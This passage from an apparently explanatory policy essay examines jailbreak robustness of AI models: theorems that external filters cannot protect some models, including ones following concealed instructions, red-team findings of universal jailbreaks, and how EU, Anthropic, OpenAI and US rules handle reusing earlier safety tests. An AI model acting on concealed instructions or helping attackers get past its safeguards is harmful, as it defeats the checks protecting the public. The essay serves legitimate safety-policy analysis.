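| 2 | All efficient prompt filters | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | The attacker and the model share a secret |
| 3 | All efficient prompt filters | Public-key encryption exists | The model holds a private key |
| 4 | Efficient output filters, even slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | Harm is hard to recognise in the answer |
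| 5 | Filters that rewrite prompts | Certain watermarks survive rewriting | The model follows a concealed instruction |

Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot make an AI system safe, and that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. Their theorems prove only that there are models no such filter can protect. A developer needs to know whether a filter protects one particular model, and nobody has shown that Claude or GPT models behave like the ones in the proofs.

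Ball and colleagues accept that their models are contrived, but reply that weaknesses that looked artificial in theory have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. As in the main theorem, jailbreaks that use ciphers require the model to understand something the filter misses. Zhu and colleagues found that a stronger Claude model handled such jailbreaks much better than a weaker one, so the theorem may become more relevant as the gap between models and their filters grows.

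The results still leave developers several options. The theorems concern filters without access to the model's internals, so they don't apply to probes that read its activations. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, though Ball and colleagues point out that the developer would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe. Output filters can also work when harm is easy to recognise. A weapon recipe is probably easier to recognise than Ball and colleagues' example of a difficult case, a business plan that quietly discriminates against some customers. The theorems also don't rule out account bans or safeguards that make most attacks slow and expensive.

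### Did the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 weaken the theorems?

AI models found several weaknesses in cryptography in 2026, and these could affect the assumptions behind the theorems. If an assumption were false, the theorem that depends on it would no longer be proven, but this would not show that filters work.

The original time-lock puzzle is the most exposed. Anyone who can quickly factor large numbers can find the two primes and use the shortcut, and a powerful enough quantum computer could factor them quickly. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and it is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect factoring. The US standards agency NIST is reconsidering how long systems vulnerable to quantum computers, including RSA and elliptic-curve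 systems, will remain adequate, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Of these two, only RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring.

Even if they do, Theorem 1 may still hold, because researchers have also built time-lock puzzles from learning with errors, a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger': Anthropic releases lattice cryptography research* (2026) reports that one paper describes a faster quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. The other three increased Anthropic's confidence in lattices without that structure. The standard form of learning with errors doesn't have it, so this basis for the theorem now looks slightly stronger.

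IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) also mentions attacks by ordinary computers on structured lattices. These build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. The attacks are only slightly faster than exponential, so they are still far too slow to count as efficient as the theorems define it.

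Theorem 2 relies on the safest assumption, which is only that some one-way function exists. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the AES cipher, but Theorem 2 depends on neither. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), mentions "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world with one-way functions but no public-key encryption. Theorem 2 would still hold in such a world, but Theorem 3 would lose its basis. Ball and colleagues also show, without any unproven assumption, that a single harmful prompt can be concealed if the attacker and the model share a long enough secret.

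### What a developer could claim

Of these methods, only forecasting could support a decision to release a whole system, and the developer's claim would have to be conditional. The developer could say that if people send the same kinds of query as in the sample, the most effective of the first n queries will probably succeed at no more than a stated rate. Such a forecast is useful for estimating how often ordinary users will get harmful answers, or how well the model resists a known family of jailbreaks, but it is a poor basis for claiming that skilled attackers will fail.

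The developer can also work backwards from a maximum acceptable risk. In the invented example, the forecast for the worst query reaches 1% at 10,000 queries. Because forecasts are often wrong by a factor of ten, a cautious developer might stop at a forecast of 0.1%, which the example reaches at about 2,600 queries. The sample would then justify a small, closely monitored trial, but not a launch to millions of people. The developer could update the forecast after the trial.

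A certificate could support a claim about one component, for example that no attacker can turn a particular refusal into an answer by replacing up to five words. Such a certificate may be useful against automated attacks that make small changes, but it covers few of the jailbreaks people found in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

The impossibility theorems undermine one argument for skipping tests, although they cannot justify a release. An external filter that protects one model may be unable to protect another, so a filter's past success does not prove that a new model behind it is safe.

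## Rules that let a developer rely on an earlier model's tests

Some written rules let developers reuse evidence from an earlier model. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer can skip outside testing of a new model that seems no riskier than one already assessed. Anthropic's policy and a US arrangement of June 2026 call for extra scrutiny of models much more capable than earlier ones, but not of models that are merely easier to jailbreak.

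### When the EU treats a new model as safe enough

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission describes the code's safety and security chapter as relevant only to a small number of companies. The experts who led the drafting expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

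Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, let a developer compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The developer makes the comparison separately for each major risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. An older model can serve as the reference if:

- it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report;
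- the developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes for a company's own models;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question;
- it scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, ignoring negligible differences and minor gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk;
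- the developer knows of no difference, including in safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

The benchmark condition concerns how much harm a model could do, since a lower score counts as safer. Resistance to jailbreaks matters mainly under the last condition, which covers only differences the developer knows about or has reason to suspect. A developer that has not attacked the new model's safeguards will know of few such differences. The Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty but doesn't specify its size.

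### What the developer can skip

The exemption does not replace the whole assessment. Before releasing any new model, the developer still has to identify its risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it has to add safeguards and start again. It also has to test the safeguards against jailbreaks, in as much depth as its decision depends on them. The exemption mostly removes outside scrutiny:

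| Requirement | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own assessment, including jailbreak tests | Yes | Yes |
| Independent outside evaluators before release | Yes, unless an early search finds none who qualify | No |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Yes, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | No |
| New report to the AI Office at least every six months | Yes, for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | No, if the status holds for every identified risk |
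| Published summary of the report | Where necessary to assess or reduce the risk | No |

Leaving outside evaluators out of jailbreak testing would be a mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of its tests, even though OpenAI had run its own very large automated search.

Evaluators who get free access after release also have a right to publish their findings, and the developer normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. The private bounties have far more restrictive secrecy terms. The developer of an exempt model doesn't have to give anyone this free access.

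A reference model can also lose its status, for example if someone publishes a universal jailbreak that makes its risks unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference for each model that relied on it, or to complete the steps it skipped. That is a long time in this industry, where Anthropic released Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5. But the six months apply only to the skipped steps. If the same jailbreak also undermines the case that one of the other models has acceptable risks, the developer has to update that model's report within a reasonable time and take measures to make its risks acceptable again.

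Small increases in risk could add up over many releases if each exempt model became the reference for the next. The wording seems to prevent this, because a reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. However, Samwald and colleagues do not say whether an assessment with some parts waived counts as complete.

### Two hypothetical releases

Suppose a developer updates a model by changing the post-training data to reduce needless refusals and retraining the probe, but keeps the same base model and classifier. The model's benchmark scores don't change. Another developer pretrains a new model and puts the old model's classifier in front of it. The new model may be more capable than the old one, or similarly capable but cheaper.

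| Condition | Updated model | New model, more capable | New model, similar ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No materially different way to cause harm | Probably met | Doubtful | Probably met |
| Benchmark scores no higher | Met | Not met | Met |
| No known difference that materially raises the risk | Depends on the new refusal training and probe | Not met | Depends on the new base model, refusal training and probe |

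The updated model would probably qualify for the exemption, although its resistance to jailbreaks could have changed a great deal. In Chang and colleagues' experiment on small models, the set of jailbreaks that worked changed more when the safety data was replaced than when the pretraining run was repeated. A developer that has deliberately changed the refusal training knows the safeguards are different, so it has to judge whether the change raises the risk. The obvious way is to attack both versions, so the exemption would spare a careful developer little of its own testing.

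The developer could also treat the update as a new version of the same model. The Code then lets the developer reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. But if the new post-training materially undermines the reasons for considering the model safe, the developer must complete another full assessment before releasing the update.

A more capable new model fails the benchmark condition even if it shares a classifier with the old one. This is the right result for a model like Fable 5, which was far better at writing exploits than Opus 4.8.

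The hardest case is a new model of similar ability to the earlier one. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, illustrates the exemption with a developer that trains three models of different sizes together, shows that Opus is safe, and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. Whether this reasoning works depends on why the first model was safe. If it could do little harm even without safeguards, so could a second model of no greater ability. But if it was safe only because its safeguards worked, equal benchmark scores are little evidence that the second model is safe. Suppose both models are equally good at writing exploits, but nobody outside the company has tested the second model's probe. If 1% of attacks get past the first model's safeguards and 5% get past the second's, attackers would succeed five times as often with the second model, even though the two have the same benchmark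 scores.

### Anthropic's trigger for new analysis

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, not with each release. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Cyberattacks, the main concern with Fable 5, are not on the list, so this rule does not require cyber tests, although Anthropic published detailed ones for that model.

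The trigger depends on capability, not robustness, so a model with the same abilities as its predecessor but weaker refusals would not set it off. Because a Risk Report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, such a model might not appear in one until about seven months after its release. Readers may learn of a decline sooner. For example, Anthropic reported in Fable 5.1's system card that the model was more likely than Fable 5 to help with harmful requests.

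Each Risk Report must describe each model's safeguards and discuss how effective they are. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, provided it justifies the grouping. It does not define "similar" or "significantly more capable", so outsiders can't easily check whether it applies them correctly. The October 2024 version of the policy was more precise, calling for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of the resources behind a model) or after six months of post-training improvements. Those triggers didn't measure robustness either, but six months of post-training could include many changes to refusals.

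The policy does set a robustness standard for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", but gives no method for comparing them. The result could depend heavily on the method, and on whether the baseline is the 2024 prototype or the more usable version that the public broke within a week. Anthropic also says it can't guarantee the outcome against attackers who keep adapting.

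Outsiders rarely have a formal role in these judgements. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that independent review is compulsory only if a model is "highly capable" and the public report is also heavily redacted. GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review.

One of Anthropic's longer-term goals is to have an internal red team that finds potential jailbreaks better than all its established bounty participants combined by the time its models can automate AI research. Such a team could attack a release candidate without giving the public access. Anthropic would still need to compare the team with bounty participants on the same system to show that it had reached the goal.

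The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework instead covers any new or updated deployment if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing safeguards report addresses the risks at that threshold. This rule takes existing safeguards into account, but someone still has to decide whether the old report fits the new model. OpenAI took a similar approach when it reused the GPT-5.6 safeguards for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

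### Early access for the US government

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, a week before the release of Fable 5. It provides for the government to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that this review is voluntary and that the order is a reduced version of a draft Trump rejected in May. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order also disclaims any power to create a licensing requirement. The government still had considerable influence, and DW reports that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

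The US executive order, like Anthropic's policy, uses capability to determine which models need attention. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), three agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of cyber abilities and set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Being easier to jailbreak than its predecessor would not push a model over that threshold if it were no better at cyberattacks.

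On 30 June, after the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside the government's testers. It also promised to share the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks, so that the government can test them independently. This addresses a weakness of the GPT-5.5 tests, in which the UK institute could not verify the final fixes. Anthropic did not say how many days of access it would give.

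### Are 30 days enough?

Thirty days is more than enough time to find the weaknesses that experts have found fastest. The UK institute developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours, and often needed only hours for GPT-5.6. Safeguards that take longer to break are harder to assess.

Suppose three experts each work eight hours a day during the 21 or so working days in the window, for a total of about 500 hours. If they have the same chance of success in every hour and need T hours on average, their chance of finding a universal jailbreak is

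1 − e^(−500/T).

| Average time needed | Example | Chance of success in 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | The institute's time on GPT-5.5 | Almost 100% |
| 100 hours | Reported time for the one universal jailbreak of Anthropic's single-classifier system | 99% |
| 3,700 hours | Total effort in Anthropic's 2025 public demonstration | 13% |

The last example includes many hours of work by non-experts, so a skilled team might do much better than 13%. If the team found nothing, the 95% lower bound on its average time to find a jailbreak would be about 500/3, or 167 hours. This would be a useful result, much better than those for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. But it would not rule out a universal jailbreak soon after release, when a large crowd can spend 167 hours on the model in an afternoon.

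The window also has to leave time for fixes. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, appropriate for most model evaluations. One such evaluation would take up nearly the whole window, leaving almost no time to fix what the testers found and attack the repaired safeguards. The testers might also start before the developer has finished the safeguards, as would probably have happened with Fable 5.

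More time might not have prevented the dispute over Fable 5, because testers looking only for help with plainly offensive tasks could have missed the Amazon technique even with several months of access.

### Safety cases and changes of model

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The EU Code similarly requires developers to explain in detail why a model's risks are acceptable and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, they have to update their report. A developer could include conditions related to jailbreak robustness, for example that experts find a universal jailbreak in under 40 hours or that the developer replaces the refusal training data.

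Anthropic recommends that all frontier developers make a "strong argument" that jailbreaks cannot reliably and sustainably defeat their safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. It says one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that developers don't need a new one for every release. But the argument would hold for the whole category only if the models in it were similar in robustness as well as ability.

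Clymer and colleagues' example safety case helps to identify which evidence a developer can reuse. They estimate separately how many people will attempt misuse, how long it takes to get past the safeguards, and how much the model helps afterwards. These estimates depend on different things:

| Estimate | After an update with unchanged abilities | After new pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Number and persistence of attackers | Reuse | Reuse with caution, since a more capable model may attract more |
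| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Measure again | Measure again |
| Help from the model after a jailbreak | Reuse, after checking that the jailbreaks don't affect it differently | Measure again |

Developers most need to repeat the estimate of how long it takes to get past the safeguards, but neither Anthropic's trigger nor the US threshold requires this when only robustness has changed. Clymer and colleagues also treat risk as something to recalculate during deployment. At a meeting with the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026, the EU's AI Office considered how information about models in real use could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.
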